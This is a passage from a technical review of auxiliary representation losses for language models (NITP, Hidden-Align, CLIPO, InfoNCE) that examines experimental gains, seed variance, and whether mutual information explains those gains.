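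With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, decoder-visible JEPA changed accuracy in the audit by +0.04 points on TURK and +0.52 on SYNTH, so LoRA did not cause the lack of a gain there. Nobody has run the same check for LLM-JEPA or for InfoNCE on separate views. TURK would be the better dataset for it because ordinary training in the audit still gets half of the answers wrong, while accuracy on SYNTH is already too high for a 14-point gain.

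## Pulling representations together without negatives: NITP and Hidden-Align

LLM-JEPA pulls together the hidden states of a description and its code and depends on ordinary next-token training to keep other states apart. Two methods from 2026 apply the same idea without paired texts. NITP adds an attraction loss to pretraining, and Hidden-Align adds one to reinforcement learning on maths problems.

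NITP and Hidden-Align both beat their baselines at every model size and avoided collapse without negatives. NITP gained 0.8 to 2.7 points on average, and Hidden-Align gained 3.8 to 6.2. The size of these gains is less certain, because the main comparisons don't show how much scores vary between training runs. A method closely related to NITP brought no general gain when its developers averaged several runs.

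### Why next-token training prevents collapse

The next-token loss already contains a force that pushes hidden states apart. Let h be a hidden state, w_y the row of the output matrix for the true next token y, and w_v the row for any token v. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* splits the loss into two terms:

−log p(y) = −h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

The first term pulls h towards the vector of the true token. The second pushes it away from the vectors of all tokens, most strongly from those to which the model assigns the highest probability. So even when an extra loss has no negatives, the main loss it is added to uses the whole vocabulary as negatives.

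Suppose half of all contexts lead to "cat" and half to "dog", and the context always determines which. If every context has the same hidden state, the model can do no better than give each word a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the two kinds of context have different hidden states, the loss can approach zero. Hong (2026) proves the general version in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*. A constant hidden state reduces the loss for predicting the next hidden state to zero, but the next-token loss then can't fall below the entropy of the tokens' overall frequencies. This collapse raises the lowest possible next-token loss by the mutual information between the next token and the text before it.

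This protection is only partial. Hong also shows that if the output matrix ignores part of the hidden state, that part can drift at random while the model still predicts the next token as well as possible.

Attraction can fail completely without a loss on the words themselves. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained an encoder to predict the hidden states of masked words from the rest of the sentence. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the targets, and no gradient passed through them. The hidden states still collapsed, and did so again in five runs on different samples of text. In a separate test with frozen encoders, this method classified film reviews with 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, compared with 81.9% for BERT's word prediction. Attraction alone can avoid collapse, though. BYOL, which also only attracts, scored at chance when its two views had masked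 words, but reached 61.8% when one view had replaced words.

Training with negatives is not a reliable substitute for word prediction either. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) split a 125-million-parameter model into two halves and blocked gradients between them, so the first half learned only from its own extra loss. When that loss was InfoNCE on future hidden states, with negatives from the same text, the final next-token loss was 7.33 nats, compared with 2.77 for ordinary training. The InfoNCE loss fell to about 0.28, far below the 8.3 expected from guessing, because the model could identify the right state by its position in the text.

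Moon and colleagues then took negatives from the same position in other texts and added a next-token loss to the first half. This prevented the collapse, but the model now matched states by recognising the document. The final loss was 2.925 with both losses and 2.799 with the next-token loss alone. Each figure comes from one seed, but the difference is about 50 times the run-to-run variation they measured.

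### NITP: predicting an early representation of the next token

NITP stands for next implicit token prediction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, take the final hidden state h_t at each position, pass it through a small network P, and train the result to match z_{t+1}, the next token's hidden state at an early layer:

L_NITP = 1 − cos(P(h_t), z_{t+1})

total loss = next-token loss + λ × L_NITP

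The positive pair is h_t and z_{t+1}, and there are no negatives. The weight λ is 1.0 or 0.8 in most models and 0.6 in the largest.

In the text "The canoe drifted towards the bank", ordinary training at the second "the" raises the probability of "bank". NITP also trains the hidden state there to predict the early-layer vector for "bank". That vector already reflects the preceding words, so it can differ from the vector for "bank" in a text about money.

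The best target layer was about a fifth of the way through the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the initial token vectors contain no context, while deep layers have discarded details that don't help predict the next word. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model with 17 layers.

| Target | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 21.10 |
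| Initial token vector | 20.72 |
| Layer 2 | 22.01 |
| Layer 4 | 23.58 |
| Layer 6 | 22.12 |
| Layer 8 | 21.22 |
| Layer 14 | 22.16 |

The theoretical argument for NITP is that it constrains the hidden state h_t in directions that ordinary training hardly constrains. If a change to h_t barely alters the scores of the likely words, the next-token loss barely changes either, but the cosine loss does respond. If we ignore the network P, the curvature of the cosine loss in any direction perpendicular to h_t is s/r², where s is the cosine similarity to the target and r is the length of h_t. This is positive whenever s is positive, so the loss holds the hidden state near its target in all those directions.

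Attraction can spread hidden states out because different tokens have different targets. During training, the final hidden states were less similar to one another and varied along more directions with NITP than with ordinary training.

### What keeps NITP from collapsing

No gradient passes through the target z_{t+1}, so the model can't lower the loss directly by making its early-layer states easier to predict. When Zhang and colleagues allowed that gradient, training often became unstable and the average score fell from 23.58 to 18.23, lower than with ordinary training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a model to predict its next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They note that next-token training already guards against collapse, but they too got better results with the gradient blocked.

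Complete collapse would also increase the model's total loss. In the 9-billion-parameter model, L_NITP ended at about 0.04, so reducing it to zero would lower the total loss by only about 0.03. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, a model that lost nearly all of its context had a next-token loss more than 4 nats higher.

A low attraction loss does not guarantee a better model. When the final hidden state was trained to match the early state of the current token instead of the next one, the loss fell to 0.03 but the benchmark average dropped to 18.75. This probably happened because the training tied the final hidden state to a token the model had already read, while the model needed that state to predict the next token.

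Zhang and colleagues did not compare NITP with InfoNCE. In their closest test, they replaced NITP with a penalty on cosine similarity between the hidden states of different tokens in a text. Training with this penalty scored 20.79, slightly below ordinary training, so pushing states apart did not reproduce NITP's gain. The experiment does not show whether adding negatives to NITP would help.

### NITP's gains and cost

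Zhang and colleagues trained seven pairs of models from scratch. In the mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only part of the network, from 0.3 billion parameters in the smallest model to 5.5 billion in the largest. Scores are averages over 13 benchmarks for the mixture-of-experts models and over seven for the dense models.

| Model | Training tokens | Ordinary training | NITP |
|---|---|---|---|
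| 1.9B mixture of experts | 105 billion | 26.65 | 27.46 |
| 3B mixture of experts | 200 billion | 31.37 | 33.49 |
| 9B mixture of experts | 330 billion | 40.27 | 42.94 |
| 45B mixture of experts | 240 billion | 52.36 | 54.02 |
| 0.5B dense | 200 billion | 24.42 | 25.44 |
| 2B dense | 330 billion | 31.91 | 33.70 |
| 3B dense | 330 billion | 37.18 | 38.53 |

The benchmarks test downstream generalisation across general knowledge, reading, common sense, maths and code. The main result is a rise from 15.3% to 21.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the 9-billion-parameter model. At 45 billion parameters, the gain on that test was only 0.6 points.

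NITP did not make the models better at predicting text. The 9-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out text was 1.841 with ordinary training and 1.840 with NITP. But the hidden states became more useful without fine-tuning. For the 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, averaged hidden states scored 41.6 on 25 embedding tasks with NITP, compared with 39.2 with ordinary training.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method adds 2.3% to training computation, and they measured a 1.8% increase in training time. They discard P after training, so the method adds no computation at inference.

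If NITP had no effect, the chance of seven gains out of seven would be 1 in 128. The size of the effect is harder to judge, since the paper reports no spread across seeds and the researchers chose the target layer and λ using similar benchmarks. In one ablation, switching NITP on after 1,000 steps, about 2% of the way through training, cut the average from 23.58 to 21.22, almost the baseline score. Either those first steps matter a great deal or separate runs can differ by a point or two.

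### A similar loss tested over several seeds

In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) also train models to predict their own later hidden states, using a cosine loss and a blocked gradient. The models have about 1.5 billion parameters, and the targets lie up to four tokens ahead, at layer 16 of 24. The results give a better idea of the noise because the researchers trained ordinary models with five seeds and the others with three.

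The extra loss for predicting all four later states did not improve the average over 22 general datasets, which was 40.3 ± 0.2 with the loss and 40.4 ± 0.7 with ordinary training. It did raise accuracy on Countdown, a planning task with arithmetic, from 46.4% to 54.0%. Predicting only the fourth state raised it to 55.5%.

Czinczoll and colleagues also added a penalty that spreads out the hidden states within each text. It slightly worsened word prediction in both versions and left the general average about the same. Pushing states apart did not help in NITP's ablation either.

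These results don't contradict NITP's, because the targets are further ahead and in a deeper layer. But the spread between seeds helps in judging whether NITP's gains could be due to chance. If NITP's averages had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. Chance could then easily produce the smallest mixture-of-experts model's 0.8-point gain, but would be less likely to produce the 2.7-point gain at 9 billion parameters.

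### Hidden-Align: pulling correct solutions together

Hidden-Align pulls representations together during reinforcement learning. The model writes ten solutions to each maths problem, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. The underlying algorithm, DAPO, turns each reward into a weight by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of the ten solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. Correct solutions to the same problem all get the same weight, however they reached the answer.

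Hidden-Align adds a loss on the last-layer hidden state at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer. For two correct solutions i and j to the same problem, it aims to reduce 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), and it ignores incorrect solutions:

total loss = DAPO loss + 0.001 × alignment loss

Before training, the hidden states of correct solutions at this position in Qwen3-4B already had an average similarity of about 0.84. Pairs of correct solutions were more alike than pairs that included a wrong one. Within the answer itself, the hidden states of correct solutions were almost identical, so the loss could change little there. Aligning them just before the answer is meant to make the model's decision depend less on the reasoning that led to it.

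Next-token prediction does little to prevent collapse at this position. The next token is the marker for every problem, so the model could use the same final hidden state each time and still predict the marker correctly. Later tokens don't use that state either, because attention uses the outputs of earlier layers. The alignment loss can therefore improve answers only by changing weights that the model also uses elsewhere. The model still needs those weights for the rest of the solution, which limits how far the collapse can spread.

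The table gives average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks with one attempt per problem.

| Model | DAPO | With Hidden-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.37 | 41.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.97 | 58.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.26 | 65.68 |

Hidden-Align also generally raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, even though making correct solutions more alike could have reduced the variety of approaches the model tries. All the tests are in mathematics and use the same answer format, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to other subjects.

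### Five losses at the same position

An ablation on Qwen3-4B compared the alignment loss with four others, all applied at the same token and layer with the same weight. The separation loss pushes correct and incorrect solutions apart. The diversity and negative losses work against the natural convergence of the hidden states. The cluster loss groups solutions without regard to whether they are correct. AIME, AMC and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The table's first row gives the scores with DAPO alone, and the other rows give the change from those scores in points.

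| Extra loss | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2024 | HMMT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 48.12 | 40.31 | 58.75 | 19.79 | 41.74 |
| Alignment | +11.05 | +10.00 | +3.40 | +7.29 | +7.94 |
| Separation | −1.77 | +1.57 | −1.39 | −0.62 | −0.55 |
| Diversity | +1.57 | +4.90 | +3.19 | +4.38 | +3.51 |
| Negative | +0.94 | +5.52 | −0.35 | +4.59 | +2.68 |
| Cluster | −1.66 | +0.42 | +1.39 | +3.33 | +0.87 |
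| Alignment and separation | −2.50 | +0.94 | +1.18 | +2.61 | +0.56 |
| Alignment and negative | +5.21 | +8.86 | +1.94 | +5.11 | +5.28 |
| Alignment and diversity | −3.64 | −2.29 | +0.49 | −1.87 | −1.82 |

Separation alone scored half a point below the baseline, and adding it to alignment removed almost all of alignment's gain. Pushing good and bad answers apart helped Nath and colleagues' reward model, but it may be redundant here because DAPO's rewards already favour correct solutions.

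The developers conclude that only alignment gives a consistent improvement, but the diversity loss also raised all four scores, by 3.5 points on average. The two losses have opposite aims, so it is odd that each helped alone and that combining them did worse than using neither. Differences of several points between runs would explain this pattern, but the ablation doesn't report the spread across training seeds. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so the 11-point gain there is about three more problems solved.

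The chosen setting scored much higher than nearby ones. Halving the weight to 0.0005 lowered the average from 49.7 to 43.8, and raising it to 0.005 lowered it to 40.4. At 0.01, training diverged. Moving the loss from layer 36, the last, to layer 32 gave 44.2, and aligning the output scores instead of the hidden states gave 42.6. All these comparisons use the same 49.7 for the full method, so if that run was lucky, every difference is exaggerated. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the method also produced gains at the other two model sizes.

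Stability late in training doesn't explain the gain either. The reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and accuracy peaked between steps 160 and 200 with both methods. With DAPO alone, the similarity between correct solutions broke down only after about 400 to 500 steps.

### Adding failed solutions as negatives

*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses InfoNCE for a similar purpose. It averages each solution's last-layer hidden states and passes the result through a learned linear layer. For each correct solution, the positive is another correct solution to the same problem, and the negatives are all the others in the group. If 12 of 16 solutions are correct, 10 of the 14 negatives are also correct. CLIPO deducts the loss from the solution's reward, up to a maximum of 0.5.

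Cui and colleagues describe this as maximising the mutual information between correct solutions to a problem. But the model samples those solutions independently, so for any given problem their mutual information is zero, whatever the model learns.

The contrastive reward raised average scores with all four reinforcement-learning algorithms in both sets of experiments. With DAPO, the average rose from 62.84 to 62.97 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 42.85 to 44.05 for a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are smaller than Hidden-Align's, but the models, training data and benchmarks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that negatives are harmful.

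Beyond mathematics, CLIPO was evaluated on four tests of general knowledge and question answering. The average gain on these tests ranged from 0.03 to 0.83 points across the four algorithms, and was 0.04 with DAPO. On MMLU, the broadest of the tests, scores fell with three of the four algorithms.

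## Whether mutual information explains the effects

NITP and Hidden-Align improved scores without any bound on mutual information, and CLIPO was designed to maximise a quantity that is zero whatever the model learns. Mutual information is most plausible as an explanation of the results when training uses InfoNCE with random negatives, because the loss then gives a valid bound.

Mutual information explains little about the effects of these objectives. In experiments on images, representations improved while the mutual information stayed exactly the same. In language models that generate text, the last token's hidden state almost certainly identifies the whole prompt already. An extra loss therefore can't add information about the prompt, only rearrange the vectors so that a classifier or a search can use that information more easily. Theories about how the vectors are arranged fit the evidence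 better, although they explain gains in retrieval more fully than gains in text generation.

### The best case for mutual information

Maximising the mutual information between the representations of two views of an item is a sensible goal if the views share exactly the information that later tasks need. A sentence and its translation, for example, share their meaning but not their wording. Encoders that keep all the shared information then keep everything the tasks require.

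InfoNCE comes close to doing this. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) splits the loss into three parts. With many negatives and matching in both directions, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

−2 I(f(X); g(Y)) + D(P‖Q₁) + D(P‖Q₂)

where f(X) and g(Y) are the two representations and P is their true joint distribution. Q₁ and Q₂ are the joint distributions that the critic's scores imply in each direction, so the two divergences measure how badly the critic fits. With an ideal critic both are zero, and lowering the loss is the same as raising the mutual information.

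A cosine critic is far from ideal, so the loss can also fall because the critic fits better, even if mutual information does not increase. Mutual information explains the benefit only if it does increase.

### How much a sample can certify

An increase in mutual information would be hard to demonstrate. Suppose a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for any data distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that for N of at least 50, this bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. The method can therefore certify about 33 nats with a million samples and about 46 with a billion. A 100-token text at 2 nats per token carries 200 nats, which would take more than 10^42 samples to certify.

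The log N ceiling therefore also applies to estimators other than InfoNCE. McAllester and Stratos show why using the KL divergence D(p‖q). They replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence from p to the mixture is at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from p, in which case they look exactly like draws from q. A method that almost always reports a valid lower bound for the mixture can therefore only rarely report more than ln N for q. The proof for mutual information uses a similar substitution.

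The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about the data. Stronger assumptions allow larger estimates, as in Abdelaleem and colleagues' tests on data with a few underlying factors. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs only a modest sample.

Mutual-information bounds that have no ceiling have high variance instead. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proves that even with the best possible critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/N, where I is the true mutual information and N is the number of samples. At 10 nats with 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least 4.7 nats.

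A poor estimate of mutual information can still provide a useful gradient. Poole and colleagues tested this on a simple artificial encoder whose true gradient they could calculate. Bounds close to InfoNCE gave the most accurate gradients when the batch and the mutual information were small, and bounds close to NWJ did better when both were large. The limits on estimation therefore undermine claims that a method raised mutual information by a specific amount, but they don't rule out an increase.

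Poole and colleagues also note that information alone does not make a representation useful, because an invertible function can scramble the representation without losing information. They trained an encoder on images of simple shapes, with a penalty that kept similar images close together. The encoder learned to represent position and size, but not rotation.

### Better representations with the same information

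In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) held mutual information fixed and found that representations still improved. They trained encoders with InfoNCE or the NWJ bound on images of handwritten digits, using the top and bottom halves of each image as the two views. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scored about 85%.

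In the main experiment, the encoders were invertible by design, so they could not lose information. The mutual information between the two representations equalled that between the two half-images, whatever the encoders' weights. Yet the estimated bound and the classifier's accuracy both rose during training. Since the true mutual information was constant, the bound must have risen because the representations came to suit the critic better.

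The researchers then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to classify. The classifier did worse than it did on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Similarly, a losslessly compressed image file contains every pixel of the original, but a linear classifier would struggle with its raw bits.

Another test used encoders that could discard information but initially left the image almost unchanged. Training made them steadily harder to invert while accuracy rose. If the loss had mainly rewarded preserving information, the encoders should have stayed close to their initial state.

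A tighter bound could accompany worse representations. Using a small neural network as the critic gave a higher NWJ bound than using a bilinear critic, which multiplies the two vectors with a learned matrix between them. But the representations trained with the network critic were barely better than raw pixels, while those trained with the bilinear critic were clearly better. This is probably because a flexible critic can match tangled representations by itself, whereas a simple one works only if the encoder has untangled them.

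Tschannen and colleagues also tested whether the type of encoder matters by training a convolutional network and a plain one to the same estimated mutual information. The convolutional network's representations gave clearly higher accuracy, even though both networks reached about 94% when trained directly on the labels.

These results come from small networks on one simple image task. They prove that mutual information does not determine the quality of a representation, but not that it is irrelevant to text. They also depend on the use of a linear classifier, since a flexible enough classifier could recover the digit from any invertible encoding. Given these results, *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) asks whether it makes sense to justify an effective loss as a loose bound on mutual information, which is not an effective objective itself.

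The LLM-JEPA ablation and Sengupta's audit can't answer that question for language models, because neither measured mutual information or held it fixed.

### A language model already keeps the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states at the last token in a transformer that reads from left to right.

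The proof treats the hidden state as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so for any two prompts, the set of weights that give both the same state either includes every possible setting or has zero volume. Some hand-chosen weights give the two prompts different states, so the set has zero volume, and random initial weights have zero probability of being in it. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't shrink a region with volume to zero volume, so training doesn't move the weights into the set either.

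If every prompt has its own hidden state, the state leaves no uncertainty about the prompt. The mutual information between them then equals the entropy of the prompt, which is its maximum, so adding another training loss can't raise it.

Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no match at any layer of any model tested. They then added every possible next token to each of ten prompts with especially similar states, and again found no match among over 343 billion pairs per model. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small's hidden states without error, although their method needed the states at every position.

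The theorem covers models with smooth activation functions trained by gradient descent on the next-token loss. It does not cover encoders such as BERT, or extra losses with a sharp corner, such as SimCTG's margin. It also covers only real prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the parts of a transformer are not one-to-one for arbitrary vectors.

Different hidden states can be very close together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two most similar states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. A later layer or a classifier may not be able to use a difference as small as 0.001.

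Information can also be useless to a simple classifier when the states are far apart. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ. The state determines the label, so it contains 1 bit of information about the label. But the best logistic regression gives each label a probability of 50% for every state, so it extracts none of that information. If the state contains a and the label instead of a and b, it holds the same information, because a and the label together determine b, but logistic regression can now extract the full bit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* develops a measure of information that depends on what the predictor can compute.

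### Information shared between two texts

Contrastive losses target the information that two texts share, not what a hidden state retains about its own prompt. Suppose a sentence carries 40 bits and its translation 42, with 30 in common. A model that gives each prompt a distinct hidden state retains all 40 bits and all 42, including details of wording that the contrastive loss is meant to remove. The two exact hidden states therefore share 30 bits both before and after training. This amount depends on which texts the researchers pair, not on the model's weights.

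Two hidden states from the same text, as in Nath and colleagues' reward model, share a large amount of information simply because both identify the text up to the earlier token.

But the vectors that a loss compares are rarely exact hidden states. SimCSE applies dropout, many methods average the states or pass them through a small network, and computers round every number. Averaging and small networks can give different prompts the same vector, and with noise, the mutual information depends on how far apart the states are. Suppose one bit of shared meaning sets a number to +0.1 or −0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added. The number carries less than 0.01 bits about the meaning. If training moves the two values to +3 and −3, the number carries more than 0.98 bits.

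Because of injectivity, a contrastive loss can't raise the mutual information between exact representations. It can raise the mutual information between noisy or compressed ones, so injectivity doesn't rule out mutual information as an explanation of the effects. But in the example, the information rose only because the values moved apart, so an explanation still has to describe how training arranges the vectors.

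### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain the benefit by that arrangement. A good representation, in their account, places positive pairs close together and spreads all items evenly. For vectors of length 1, they measure the two properties as

L_align = E_pos[ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ]

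L_uniform = log E_random[ exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) ]

The first average is over positive pairs and the second is over random pairs. Lower values are better for both. The exponent and the factor of 2 are adjustable, and the values used here are common choices.

A small example has four equally likely sentences on a circle, each with one partner. The uniformity column compares the four sentences with each other.

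| Arrangement | L_align | L_uniform | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 90° apart, partners 10° away | 0.03 | −4.40 | 2 bits |
| Sentences 90° apart, partners 90° away | 2.00 | −4.40 | 2 bits |
| Sentences 10° apart, partners in the same place | 0.00 | −0.19 | 2 bits |
| Everything in the same place | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 bits |

In the first three arrangements, a sentence's vector determines its partner's, so the mutual information is 2 bits in all three. Only the first is good for search by cosine similarity. In the second, each partner lies exactly where another sentence does, so a search would return the wrong sentence. In the third, all the vectors are crowded into 30°, so a little noise could change the result. The two measures detect these faults, but mutual information doesn't.

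Wang and Isola proved that with unlimited negatives, InfoNCE becomes the sum of an attraction term and a spreading term. Gao and colleagues later used the same limit for SimCSE. Perfect alignment minimises the attraction term, and a perfectly even spread minimises the spreading term. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) adds a proof that no other distribution minimises the spreading term. A model may not be able to achieve both perfect alignment and a perfectly even spread, since a finite set of items with perfectly aligned partners occupies only a finite number of points.

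Their experiments support a causal role for both properties. They took an image encoder trained at a poor temperature and continued training it with the two measures as losses. Accuracy fell when they optimised either measure alone and rose when they optimised both.

The evidence for text is weaker. Wang and Isola also trained encoders from scratch with the two measures in place of the contrastive loss. The table gives the accuracy of the best encoder of each kind. The text encoders were recurrent networks that learned from neighbouring sentences in books.

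| Test | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (images) | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet-100 (images) | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| Film reviews (text) | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Product reviews (text) | 83.9 | 81.0 |

On text, the replacement did 3 to 4 points worse, although the paper calls it comparable or better overall. Across the 108 text encoders, low values of both measures still tended to go with higher accuracy.

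Neither measure can be used to decide which items should form a positive pair, and the comparison of whitening with SimCSE showed that an even spread is not enough without good pairs. The theory also concerns tasks that use the vectors directly or through a simple classifier, so it gives no reason to expect better generated text. In Sengupta's audit, large changes in the similarity between hidden states hardly affected accuracy.

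### Content, style and what the loss removes

*A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024) derives the attraction and the spreading from a model of how the data arise. One unobserved variable sets an item's content, such as what a sentence means, and another sets its style, such as its language and wording. The two items in a positive pair have the same content but different styles.

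Fitting this model to data pulls together representations with the same content, but reconstruction counteracts this by requiring each representation to keep enough detail to rebuild its own item, including the style. InfoNCE also pulls representations together, but it has no reconstruction term. It prevents collapse by spreading the representations out, which raises their entropy.

An objective that combines attraction with high entropy has the form of mutual information, which is an entropy minus a conditional entropy. Bizeul and colleagues conclude that mutual information appears in the formula because entropy has replaced reconstruction, and that it isn't the source of the benefit. They also point out that an ideal critic's log ratio has no lower bound, yet cosine similarity, which can't go below −1, works better in practice than an unbounded dot product.

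Their theory predicts that contrastive training removes style. To test this, they trained a generative model with the reconstruction term on images. It identified hair colour in photographs of faces better than contrastive methods did. Hair colour counts as style here because the training pairs varied an image's colours. The model was much worse at recognising objects in the more varied CIFAR-10 images, with 51.8% accuracy against 67.4% for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method.

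Contrastive training often removes style only partly. In *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, a linear regression on an image's contrastive representation could still recover how the image had been altered. The critic there included a small network that can give different representations the same output, so training could match the outputs for two versions of an image without making their representations identical. A penalty that made representations change less when an image was altered improved accuracy on later tasks.

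All these experiments used images, but the theory suggests a reason to keep the next-token loss when training language models. A model that still has to predict the right words can't discard all information about the wording, so this loss may have some of the same effect as reconstruction. That would fit the results for ULME, which kept its scores in maths and general knowledge only when the next-token loss was kept.

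### What InfoNCE generalises to

Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, describes more exactly what a model learns from InfoNCE by considering a search over k texts that the model has not seen. The learned search picks each text with a probability proportional to exp(cos/τ), where cos is the text's cosine similarity to the query. An ideal search would weight each text by how much more likely it is than a random text to be the query's positive.

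Whiteley proves that the suitably normalised InfoNCE loss with k negatives is close to the cross-entropy between the two searches. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Minimising the loss therefore trains the model to reproduce the notion of similarity that the researchers built into the positive pairs when it is given new texts.

*Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) reaches a related result for individual pairs of items. During training, the softmax probability that two items match moves towards

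c₁ / (c₁ + (n−1)c₂)

where n is the number of candidates, and c₁ and c₂ reflect how often the two occur as a positive and as a negative pair. Nothing in this target refers to a later task.

Temperature limits how selective the search can be. At τ = 1, the best match gets at most e², or about 7.4, times the probability of the worst. At τ = 0.05, the limit is e⁴⁰. This may partly explain why supervised SimCSE scored 22 points lower at τ = 1 than at τ = 0.05.

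Some earlier bounds on the gap between training and test loss grew with the square root of the number of negatives, which suggested that more negatives could make a model generalise worse, although in practice they often help. Whiteley's bound levels off as the number of negatives grows, for embeddings that change smoothly with their parameters. It assumes that training examples are independent, which is not true of in-batch negatives because each text is used in many comparisons.

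A low InfoNCE loss does not guarantee good results on other tasks. As Whiteley recounts, Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2019 that a low loss can limit the error of a linear classifier, but they assumed that positives come from the same class. Bizeul and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Saunshi and colleagues that, for typical datasets, no such guarantee is possible without considering the model's architecture. Tschannen and colleagues' comparison of encoders also suggests that architecture matters.

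This explanation fits the results for text better than mutual information does. InfoXLM and SimCSE improved most on tests that compare vectors the way their training losses did, and much less on classification.

### Information measured layer by layer

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, offer the most direct evidence linking information in a language model's hidden states to out-of-distribution accuracy. They fine-tuned four models and estimated the mutual information between each layer's hidden state and the correct next token. In the clearest case, GPT-2 Small learned to continue number sequences that rise by a fixed step and wrap around at 13. The out-of-distribution sequences wrap around at other numbers between 5 and 25. The researchers also measured accuracy when the model stopped after a given layer.

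| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0185 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.1883 | 0.2 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 79.2 | 52.7 |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 93.2 | 50.0 |

Estimated information and out-of-distribution accuracy both peak at layer 10. Chang and colleagues conclude that middle layers hold the features that generalise, while the last layers memorise patterns from the training data.

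The estimate is not mutual information in the usual sense, which complicates the natural next step of adding a loss to raise that information. Choosing among 13 equally likely answers with 93% accuracy requires at least 2.1 nats, over 100 times the estimate for layer 12. If every layer keeps prompts distinct, as experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues suggest, and the prompt determines the answer, then every layer has the same true mutual information with the answer. The estimate is computed from similarities among hidden states and similarities among answers, so it probably reflects how well the two sets agree.

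The mutual-information estimate also does not reliably predict accuracy. Layers 6 and 12 have almost the same estimate, but their out-of-distribution accuracy is 0% and 50%. Layer 8 is unusual, with 35% accuracy on out-of-distribution sequences and almost none on in-distribution ones. The output matrix was trained on the last layer's vectors, so accuracy at earlier layers may partly reflect how well their vectors suit that matrix.

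Even a reliable correlation between mutual information and accuracy would not show that one causes the other. The table compares layers of one trained model, and deeper layers have had more steps in which to compute the answer. That computation could raise both information and accuracy. If so, a loss could raise the estimate by rearranging the vectors without improving the computation.

In their one intervention, Chang and colleagues froze the weights and trained a single multiplier for each layer's update. When they trained the multipliers on out-of-distribution data, the middle layers contributed more, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on unfamiliar common-sense questions rose from 0% to 21.1%. This shows that changing the balance between layers can help when examples of the new data are available, but not that raising the information in a layer would help without them. Testing that would require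 training the same model with and without a loss that raises this information, over several seeds, and comparing accuracy on data that neither version had seen.
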